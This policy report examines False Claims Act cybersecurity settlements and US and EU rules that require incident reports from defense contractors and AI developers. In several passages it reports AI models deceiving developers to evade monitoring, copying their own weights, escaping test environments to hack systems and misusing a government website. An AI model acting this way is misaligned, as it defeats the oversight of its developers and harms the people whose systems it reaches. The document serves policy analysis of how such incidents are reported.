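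A private person can bring the case on the government's behalf in a *qui tam* suit. The court keeps the complaint secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over. The whistleblower generally receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government joins the case and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't. This arrangement fits cybersecurity cases because an employee who runs the network may know that the official score is false when the government has no reason to doubt it.

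Honeywell Aerospace settled a whistleblower's March 2022 lawsuit in August 2026 without admitting liability. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) sets the payment at $2,042,518.80, including $972,628 in restitution. The payment is exactly 2.1 times the restitution, well below the triple damages Honeywell risked at trial. The whistleblower received $375,823.46, or 18.4 percent of the payment, and Honeywell paid another $350,000 for her legal costs. The government kept its right to bring criminal charges or debar the company.

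### The main settlements

| Announced | Contractor | Amount | How the case began |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Aerojet Rocketdyne | $9 million | Whistleblower |
| October 2024 | Penn State | $1.25 million | Whistleblower |
| March 2025 | MORSECORP | $4.6 million | Whistleblower |
| May 2025 | Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | Whistleblower |
| July 2025 | Aero Turbine and Gallant | $1.75 million | Company's own disclosure |
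| September 2025 | Georgia Tech | $875,000 | Whistleblowers |
| December 2025 | Swiss Automation | About $420,000 | Whistleblower |
| June 2026 | LOGZONE | $507,144 | Government assessment |
| September 2026 | Honeywell Aerospace | $2.04 million | Whistleblower |

These nine settlements total about $28.8 million over four years. The government recovered more than $6.8 billion under the act in fiscal 2025 alone, mostly from health care. An $8.4 million settlement is a minor expense for a company the size of Raytheon, but half a million dollars could badly hurt a small supplier.

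The first important test was a case against Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines. Brian Markus, its former head of cybersecurity, alleged that the company had misrepresented its compliance to win defense and NASA contracts. Aerojet replied that it had told the government it was not fully compliant. In 2019 a judge refused to dismiss the case, because Markus alleged that the company had not revealed how serious the gaps were. A company can't rely on a vague admission of noncompliance if it knows the gaps are much worse than it has disclosed. The case settled on the second day of trial in 2022, and Markus received $2.61 million.

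Penn State allegedly failed to implement required controls, misstated when it would implement them, and used a cloud provider that didn't meet the department's requirements. Georgia Tech allegedly ran a cybersecurity research lab without antivirus software and submitted a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist, instead of a score for the lab's own system. Georgia Tech argued that the security rules did not apply because its work was fundamental research. It settled before trial, so the court never ruled on that argument.

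Raytheon's case concerned an internal development system that it used for unclassified work on 29 defense contracts, according to KMAJ's *Raytheon, Nightwing to Pay $8.4M Cybersecurity Settlement*. The whistleblower was Raytheon's former director of engineering, according to Foley & Lardner's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Reinforces the Enforcement Trend* (2025). Nightwing was a party to the settlement even though it only bought the business in 2024. The alleged conduct had ended in 2021, according to the Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*.

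The Swiss Automation case matters more for subcontractors than the company's small payment suggests. The company machined parts for other government contractors and allegedly failed to protect their technical drawings, according to Arnold & Porter's *NIST SP Standards Strike Again* (2025). The False Claims Act reaches further down the supply chain than any contract remedy, because the government can sue a machine shop for causing a customer to submit false claims even when it has no contract with the shop to terminate.

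The LOGZONE settlement of 2026 came directly from the government's assessment, with no whistleblower, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*. The case covered two Navy contracts between May 2021 and March 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. The other 2026 settlement, with Honeywell, began with a whistleblower's lawsuit. It involved alleged security failures on two internal networks under a single contract from April 2020 to December 2023, and the alleged failures continued for 21 months after the whistleblower sued.

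### MORSECORP's email host

Unlike most of these contractors, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company that works for the Army and Air Force, admitted the facts behind its settlement. From January 2018 to September 2022, it used an outside company to host its email. It did not require and ensure that the host met security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate or complied with the Defense Department's requirements on incident reports, malicious software, evidence and investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

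The settlement agreement (Department of Justice, 2025) quotes both the security and reporting requirements of the cloud paragraph. This supports the cautious view that a contractor needs more from its provider than good security, but doesn't prove it. No court ruled on the question, and MORSECORP's host failed both requirements, so the case doesn't show how much the reporting requirement matters by itself.

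MORSECORP was liable because it billed the government while knowing that it had not secured the commitments its contracts required from its email host. The admitted facts don't include a break-in at the host, which was not a party to the settlement and paid nothing. If an AI clause copied this structure, an integrator could owe the government damages because a model developer refused to promise incident reports, while the developer would owe the government nothing.

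MORSECORP had also not implemented all the required controls, and for three years it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its covered systems. In January 2021 it gave itself a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its true score was -142. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* recounts the whistleblower's claim that the consultant found the company out of compliance with 78 percent of the controls. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

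That delay probably hurt the company more than the original mistake. Before July 2022 it might have argued that it misunderstood a complicated scoring system, but after that it had a written report showing that the government was relying on a false score, and it kept sending invoices. The whistleblower received $851,000, or 18.5 percent of the settlement, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*.

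### Why a late report is harder to prosecute

The Justice Department launched its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021 to target deficient security products, false statements about security, and knowing violations of duties to monitor and report incidents. But in none of the nine settlements above did the government accuse a defense contractor of reporting a particular incident late or not at all. The closest case is MORSECORP's, in which the company had failed to make its email host accept the reporting terms.

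A safeguarding failure leaves better evidence than a failure to report an incident. The government can compare the written list of 110 requirements with the contractor's dated score and the state of its network. A safeguarding failure also often lasts for years, so it affects many invoices, and several employees are likely to know about it. An unreported incident is a single event, and the government may never learn that it happened.

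Even when the government learns of an incident, it has to show that the incident was reportable and that the company had discovered it. The clause doesn't define discovery, so a company that reports on the tenth day can say it had only an unexplained alert until the eighth. The company's own staff wrote most of the records that could prove otherwise.

Materiality is even harder to prove. GAO estimated that about half of contractors' reports arrived late, and if the department knowingly kept paying those companies, a contractor could cite that as evidence that the deadline didn't affect payment. The government would also struggle to calculate its financial loss from a week's delay, whereas with missing security controls it can at least argue that it paid for something it didn't receive.

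Deliberate concealment would make a much stronger case. If the machine shop's manager told staff in writing not to report a break-in because the customer might cancel, that message would make knowledge easy to prove, and a whistleblower could supply it. The act is therefore better suited to punishing cover-ups than to enforcing a 72-hour deadline.

### Do penalties discourage reporting?

Contractors sometimes argue that heavy penalties make companies afraid to look for problems or report them. The legal protections for companies that report only partly address this concern, because they don't excuse false claims that an investigation later uncovers.

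A company with a false score therefore has a reason not to report an incident. A report can prompt the department to assess the company's security, and an assessment can end in a fraud settlement, as it did for LOGZONE. A company that honestly reported a low score has much less to fear, because it has already told the government about its weaknesses. The risk of a settlement probably deters reporting most at the companies whose incidents the department most needs to hear about.

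Hiding an incident is also risky. Seven of the nine cases above began with whistleblowers, and several employees usually know about a break-in. A company that hides one must trust all of them not to report it, including those it later dismisses.

The act also gives companies some reason to come forward. A company may face double damages instead of triple if it discloses a violation within 30 days of learning about it, before any legal action begins, and cooperates fully. Justice Department guidelines offer further credit. Aero Turbine, which maintains military aircraft engines, and its private equity owner, Gallant, received this credit after disclosing their violations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors*. The violations included giving an Egyptian software company access to sensitive defense information. They still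 paid $1.75 million, so other companies might wonder whether disclosure is worth it. The settlement doesn't show what they would have paid if a whistleblower had come forward first.

MORSECORP's legal position worsened once its consultant told it the true score, which might tempt other companies not to hire one. But deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard also count as knowledge under the law, so avoiding an audit in order not to know is no defense. Because negligence isn't fraud, companies that are merely careless still have some advantage.

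Enforcement doesn't seem to have discouraged contractors in general from reporting. They now file about twice as many mandatory reports as before these settlements began, though attacks and detection may have increased even faster. A better test would compare how often companies with accurate and inaccurate scores report. The department could attempt this by matching DC3's records with the results of government assessments.

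## What must AI developers already report?

The defense clause applies only to companies that agree to it in a contract. California, New York and the European Union have instead passed laws requiring model developers to report incidents. These laws apply based on which model was involved, regardless of whose data it handled, so they avoid the limit that kept TRANSCOM from learning about break-ins at its reserve airlines. But the reports go to state and European officials, and none of the three laws requires a developer to warn an agency that uses its model. The White House has also demanded incident reports, but no law requires developers to comply.

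### The three laws

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law requires frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the office must also accept reports from the public, which could include employees and customers.

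The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is closer to California's law than the original was. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It adopts some of California's key definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general enforces the act, and private citizens can't sue under it, according to IRMI, an insurance reference publisher.

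The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. It applies to American developers that offer such a model in the EU. CGTN (2026) contrasted the Act's binding duties on testing and incident reporting with the voluntary approach in the US. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act sets no deadline in days, but a Code of Practice does. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused.

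| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers, defined much as in California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Injury after tampering with or theft of a model, injury from loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception of the developer | Much the same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights; the Code adds serious security breaches |
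| Clock starts | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Awareness that the model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
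| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law, but officials may share reports | Wider access to reports than in California | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |

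Both state laws exclude models trained with less than the threshold amount of computing, however capable they are. This may already exclude many important models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The state laws count computing used for later fine-tuning, so their totals could be higher than Kaplan's. Unless fine-tuning brings those models above the threshold, neither state requires a report about them, even when somebody dies. The EU's threshold is one-tenth of the states' threshold.

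The penalties also differ. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes, but only from large developers, which the law defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's revenue. The EU could fine a developer with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million. New York's penalties are $1 million and $3 million, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), down from $10 million and $30 million in an early print of the bill.

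### Whether someone has to get hurt

California usually requires AI developers to report an incident only if someone has been hurt. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies when a developer loses control of a model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The law also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

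The one exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards.

Under the defense clause, by contrast, a potentially adverse effect is enough to make something a cyber incident. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and studied it for a year, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft to California until it learned that someone had used the model to injure a person.

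New York considered a broader rule. An early print of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, listed theft, accidental release and "escape" of model weights as safety incidents. These counted even if nobody was hurt, provided they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also appears to follow California's list of incidents, so theft of weights alone probably doesn't count.

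The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires harm, though a single death is enough. The Code of Practice covers theft as well. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The defense clause sets no deadlines for follow-on reports. The Code's deadlines will help only if the AI Office notices when an update is missing.

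### Incidents during testing and internal use

Developers run their newest models internally for months before release, so a reporting rule that ignored this period would miss many incidents. SB 53 covers this period and requires a report to state whether the incident "was associated with internal use of a frontier model," according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York requires the same statement.

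Every three months, large developers in California must also send the Office of Emergency Services assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. These confidential summaries cover what might go wrong, and a developer can file one on time without mentioning a recent near miss. New York's office must likewise run two reporting channels.

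Misbehavior during testing is harder to classify. California's deception category excludes behavior that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it, which is sensible because a developer that tries to make a model misbehave should not have to report each success. But the exclusion doesn't apply if a model misbehaves during a test of something else. The developer then has to decide whether the behavior was deceptive, whether the model was trying to subvert its controls, and how much the catastrophic risk rose. Two honest companies could easily answer differently, as TRANSCOM's contractors did when deciding what made an attacker an advanced persistent threat.

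The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act defines it as a planned trial outside a simulated environment. An agent that unexpectedly escapes from a simulation onto the live internet fits neither description well. In October 2026, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* reported that some lawyers think the exemption keeps the Act from applying to such incidents.

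### When the clock starts

SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery and, like the defense clause, leaves some doubt about when a company has discovered something. New York may have partly solved this problem. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says developers must report whenever they "reasonably believe" that an incident has occurred. Axios described the 72-hour deadline as running from when the company determines that an incident occurred, which would favor a company that investigates slowly. Under the Senate's wording, a company can't delay the deadline by withholding a final judgment. If an analyst knows enough on Monday to believe that a model has caused an injury, the company has until Thursday to report it, even if its lawyers confirm the facts a week later.

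Defense contractors missed their 72-hour deadline on about half their reports, so many AI developers would probably miss one too. California's 15-day deadline is more realistic for a full account but slow for a warning. The state's 24-hour rule helps only when the developer can already see that someone is in imminent danger.

### What the White House has asked for

No federal law now requires model developers in general to report AI safety incidents. These are events in which a model, or a failure to secure or control it, causes or could cause serious harm. The closest thing to a federal agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary document that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

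The voluntary White House AI safety accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The team and the auditor report to the committee, so their findings stay inside the company. Neither Mascellino's article nor *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a commitment to report incidents to the government. The signatories did agree to make sure their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements.

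The administration took a harder line ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

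The task force's statement does not define an incident, specify a penalty, or set a deadline more precise than "immediately." Even TRANSCOM's clause was more specific about what companies had to report. The statement mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, presumably the accord, but a voluntary agreement is a weak basis for a mandatory duty. The companies may comply anyway, because the administration has other ways to put pressure on them and several want its business.

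Anthropic's disclosure also shows how long a report can take without a fixed deadline. The applications dated from May and August. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on October 8, at least eight days later. The federal government learned that a model had misused a government website because Anthropic chose to report it. SB 53 probably would not have required a report, since nobody was hurt and the model doesn't seem to have deceived Anthropic to get around the company's controls.

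On October 15 the task force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to build a reporting system. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). At the same meeting, the task force started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI, but it did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael can build on DC3, which the department already has.

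The next day, three federal agencies published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. These practices are also voluntary. In early December, task force officials met the accord's six signatories, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An auditor could discover that a developer had kept an incident secret, but under the accord the auditor would report this to the developer's board.

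The task force may also be trying to make reporting safer for companies. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of developers that report critical incidents. Emergent sells software for building apps, so this claim needs confirmation from a better source. Such a policy would go further than the limited protection in the defense rules.

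Some developers have written their own rules in the meantime. OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment (cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions) and disclosed six more incidents alongside it (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). As with DC3's voluntary program, the companies that publish the most incidents may simply be the ones most willing to look for them.

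### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, and none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
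- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others.

The draft SAFE AI Act would probably change reporting the most. Evaluators working inside a company could learn of some incidents without waiting for a report. But the Act's liability rule would make each report a possible admission in a lawsuit, so unless companies that report get some protection, the two measures could work against each other. Most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

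None of the three would override stronger state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argued that Congress could plausibly create an incident-reporting system. In Thallam's view, the recent failures at AI companies came from faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented. If so, reports would be especially useful to other developers, whose tests may have the same faults. DC3 already uses contractors' reports to help other contractors.

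### Filings and enforcement so far

The public can't easily tell how well the reporting duty in the California Legislature's *SB 53* works, because the law exempts incident reports from the state's public records act. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with anonymized totals. A low total will be hard to interpret because, like the figure of 518 defense reports a year, it won't show how many incidents went unreported. The law covers so few developers and defines incidents so narrowly that zero reports could mean either that no reportable incidents occurred or that developers failed to report them.

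New York's reporting requirement has not taken effect yet. The state's new office must publish an annual report on AI safety. It can also write rules, so it could still clarify what developers must include in their own reports.

The EU may provide the first real test. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation could settle whether the research exemption covers such incidents. It could also make other developers more careful about what they disclose, since these two drew attention by publishing their own failures.

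### What a government customer would learn

An American agency might use a model through an integrator's system hosted on a commercial platform. If an intruder stole the weights from the developer's research cluster, they could search their own copy for inputs that make the model misbehave, without the developer noticing, and later try those inputs against the agency's system. A developer that has signed the EU's Code must report the theft to the AI Office within five days. California doesn't require a report until someone is hurt, and New York probably doesn't either. The AI Office could therefore know about the theft while the agency went on using the model.

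Even a reportable incident might never reach the agency. California may share reports with the federal government but doesn't have to, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. State officials also wouldn't know whom to warn, because a report to California or New York doesn't have to list the developer's customers. It must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The defense form has a field for affected contracts, but even with that information DC3 can't always tell whom to alert.

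Many failures that would worry an agency fall below these thresholds. A model that put hidden flaws into software it wrote for a tax agency might cause years of trouble without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer in the way SB 53 describes. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. If a model malfunctioned during a lawful military operation, its developer could argue that the catastrophic-harm category didn't apply, even if many people died.

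The state laws don't cover integrators or platforms either, unless those companies train frontier models themselves. But integrators and platforms are often the first to see a model fail in a government system, and they know which agency is affected.

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows it then also meets California's reporting requirements. A federal contract clause might qualify if it were part of the procurement regulations, though the office could object that such a clause binds only developers that accept it. Developers would have more reason to accept the clause if it let them file one report instead of two.

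## How far do current federal AI contract clauses go?

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from. Since October 19, 2026, new contracts to sell AI systems through GSA have had to include a clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, that requires contractors to report when a model's safeguards get weaker. This clause is the closest thing in federal contracting to an AI reporting rule. But GSA wrote it mainly to protect government data, and it probably doesn't require anyone to report the theft of a model or a dangerous failure during testing.

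### Attempts to widen incident reporting

The October 2023 proposed rule *Cyber Threat and Incident Reporting and Information Sharing* (FAR Case 2021-017) would have extended incident reporting to contractors across the government. Contractors would have had eight hours from discovering a possible security incident to report it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They would then have had to update the report every 72 hours until they had dealt with the incident.

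The proposal covered incidents involving information technology supplied to the government, or the systems a contractor used to develop or provide it. The duty to report therefore didn't depend on whether an intruder had reached government data. If a developer had sold its model to an agency, it might have had to report the theft of that model from its own network.

The rule was still a proposal two years later. The government-wide 72-hour rules nearing completion in October 2026 set a more realistic deadline than eight hours, but they apply to breaches of sensitive information. This is the same data-based trigger that let TRANSCOM's reserve airlines leave incidents unreported.

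Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to create a security framework for the AI it buys and to write that framework into the DFARS. The framework is to cover risks such as model theft and tampering with training data. It is meant for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, so it could apply to a developer's own network.

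Section 1513 does not itself require contractors to report anything, so any reporting duty would depend on the clause the department writes. Congress pointed to CMMC as a model to build on, but the department has since suspended much of that program.

### The March draft

GSA published the first draft of its AI procurement clause on March 6, 2026, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contracting officers to put the clause in every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities." Contractors would have had to disclose any AI system they used to do the work, even if the government never used it.

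The reporting terms resembled those of the defense clause. Contractors had to report security incidents within 72 hours and preserve evidence for 90 days. They also had to send daily updates, which the defense clause doesn't require. Daily updates might have prevented the shortage of follow-up reports at DC3, though a small company could spend much of each day writing them during an emergency.

The draft took its definition of "incident" from federal statute, as Fox Rothschild noted. Federal information security law defines an incident as an event that endangers information or a computer system, or that breaks security rules or the law. That would cover a break-in at a chatbot's host, but probably not a chatbot giving thousands of people wrong medical advice, because the advice wouldn't endanger anyone's system or data.

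Industry objected to nearly all of it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies that sell commercial products to the government, listed incident reporting among its members' concerns. It warned that heavy requirements could drive companies out of the market and leave the government "less, not more, secure." Contractors have given similar warnings about most new procurement rules, including the defense clause, but the defense industry continued to accept contracts.

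### The June draft

GSA published a narrower draft in June, with a new title that limited it to data in large language models. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the June draft applied only where a model would process government data, and exempted AI that was incidental to a purchase or built into common products such as word processors. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists other concessions, including protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix problems before GSA terminated a contract for cause.

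GSA's updated clause keeps the 72-hour incident notice requirement, according to PubK Group, a publisher on government contracting. It replaces the March draft's "change management" rules with a duty to notify GSA of changes to the model, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*.

The June draft's flowdown provisions were ambitious. They required prime contractors to pass the relevant requirements to whichever companies filled the four roles the draft defined: the developer that builds the model, the operator that runs it, the integrator that builds it into a larger system, and the service provider. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) pointed out that this reached companies that might have no part in the prime contract.

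Suppose a benefits agency buys an AI assistant for its caseworkers from an integrator, which is the prime contractor. The integrator built the assistant on a cloud platform that hosts another company's model. Under the June draft, the integrator would have had to pass requirements to the platform as the operator and to the model's maker as the developer. The law firm Jones Walker observed that this made prime contractors work out which role each vendor played. That is easy for the benefits assistant, but harder for a product that sends different questions to different models.

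### The final clause

GSA held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments over the summer. On September 28 it announced the final text, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. The text is a class deviation, and formal rulemaking will follow.

Contracting officers had to use the clause in new solicitations from October 19 and could use it sooner. They can choose whether to add it to existing contracts. The memorandum *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) sets out the general rule that a change to an existing contract needs "appropriate consideration," meaning the contractor gets something in return. GSA also scheduled the clause for a November 6 update of its Multiple Award Schedule, the large set of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial goods and services. Because the deviation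 applies to GSA's own procurements, a department that negotiates directly with a developer doesn't have to include the clause.

The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI. Will (2026) explained in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it generally doesn't cover a contractor that uses a chatbot internally to write its progress reports. But GSA extended the clause to AI-enabled document and productivity tools, reversing part of the June exemption. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) gives two conditions for coverage: the language model must be a material feature of the product, and it must receive or produce government data.

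GSA also deleted the definitions of the four roles. Prime contractors now have to pass the clause to a subcontractor only if the subcontractor designs, develops, deploys, operates or monitors the model and also "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data." In the benefits agency's case, the platform meets both conditions. The developer meets the first, but it falls outside the clause if it never handles the agency's data.

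### What a contractor must report, and when

The shortest deadline is for violations of the clause itself. A contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation, according to Wiley. Showing one agency's case files to another customer would almost certainly put the assistant's contractor in material violation, because the clause restricts who may have government data. The June draft would have required notice of any "known non-adherence," in the words of the law firm Venable (2026), so a contractor may now have more discretion to decide that a violation was too small to report.

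The defense clause requires a company to report a break-in even if its security was excellent. GSA's 72-hour rule instead requires contractors to report violations of the clause, so one that complied fully may have nothing to report even if something went badly wrong. A contractor that does report is admitting that it broke its contract, which gives it a strong reason to call a violation immaterial.

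The contractor's second duty is to report, within seven calendar days, any material change to the model that materially increases bias in its answers, weakens its safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or makes it less truthful or less capable. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what negative effects it found, according to Zava's (2026) blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

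This goes beyond anything in the defense clause because it applies even when nobody breaks into a computer and no data leaks. If the platform loosened a filter because caseworkers complained that the assistant refused too many questions, and the assistant then began helping with requests it should have refused, the agency would be entitled to know.

The duty covers only changes, though, and it seems to assume they are deliberate, since the notice must state the change's purpose. If an outsider published a way to defeat the safeguards of an unaltered model, the contractor probably wouldn't have to give notice, even though the assistant would be just as unsafe as if the platform had removed the filter. The contractor probably wouldn't have to give notice either if a tester discovered a dangerous ability that the model had always had.

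The seven days also run from when the contractor identifies the change, as Zava notes, so the notice isn't an advance warning. Suppose the platform updates the model on November 2, and tests on November 20 show that it now invents legal citations. If the seven days start with the test results, the notice is due on November 27, after the agency has been using the worse model for 25 days. A company that ran no tests might never identify the problem. GSA has partly dealt with this by requiring the notice to describe the evaluation and by keeping the right to run its own tests, but the description requirement applies only when a company sends a notice.

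Contractors must also warn the government before a model is retired. They must make reasonable efforts to keep both the old model and its replacement available to the government for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. If an outside provider decides to retire the model, the contractor must pass on the provider's notice within five business days. The benefits agency's integrator can't stop the developer from retiring its model, and GSA seems to have accepted this.

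It is less clear whether the duty to report security incidents survived. Neither Will nor Zava mentions one in the final text, although both describe its other notices in some detail. Neither account covers every paragraph, so the omission is only weak evidence that GSA dropped the duty. If it did, contractors would usually still have to report a leak of government data as a violation. They would no longer have to report some less obvious incidents, such as when an intruder got into the platform through no fault of the contractor and perhaps took nothing.

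### Records that would help an investigation

Some of the clause's other terms could matter more after an incident than its deadlines. For agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps the system recorded, the models it used, the sources it consulted and any access by human reviewers. The requirement covers only what the system records. If a product lacks a required capability when GSA awards the contract, the contractor can offer an interim substitute while making its best efforts to develop that capability.

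The agency can also run its own automated benchmarks on the version of the system its users have. The June draft let the government test without notice and withhold its methods from the contractor unless the government took action over biased answers, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final clause keeps the right to test for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and other factors. It also lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

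Testing would catch some failures that contractors don't report, if the agency has people who can write and run the tests. The defense clause gives the Pentagon no similar way to discover an unreported break-in.

The deletion requirement could hinder an investigation. When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom-built material, including backups, caches and the weights of any model it fine-tuned for the agency, unless instructed otherwise in writing. This is sensible for privacy, but if the benefits agency discovered in the contract's last week that the assistant had been wrongly rejecting applicants, the agency would have to send those instructions quickly or lose much of the evidence. The March draft's 90-day preservation rule addressed this problem for security incidents.

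### Best efforts and attestations

A prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, but GSA doesn't expect it to guarantee what its suppliers do. The contractor must use "best efforts" to vet and oversee them, which in contract law generally means making a serious attempt without promising success.

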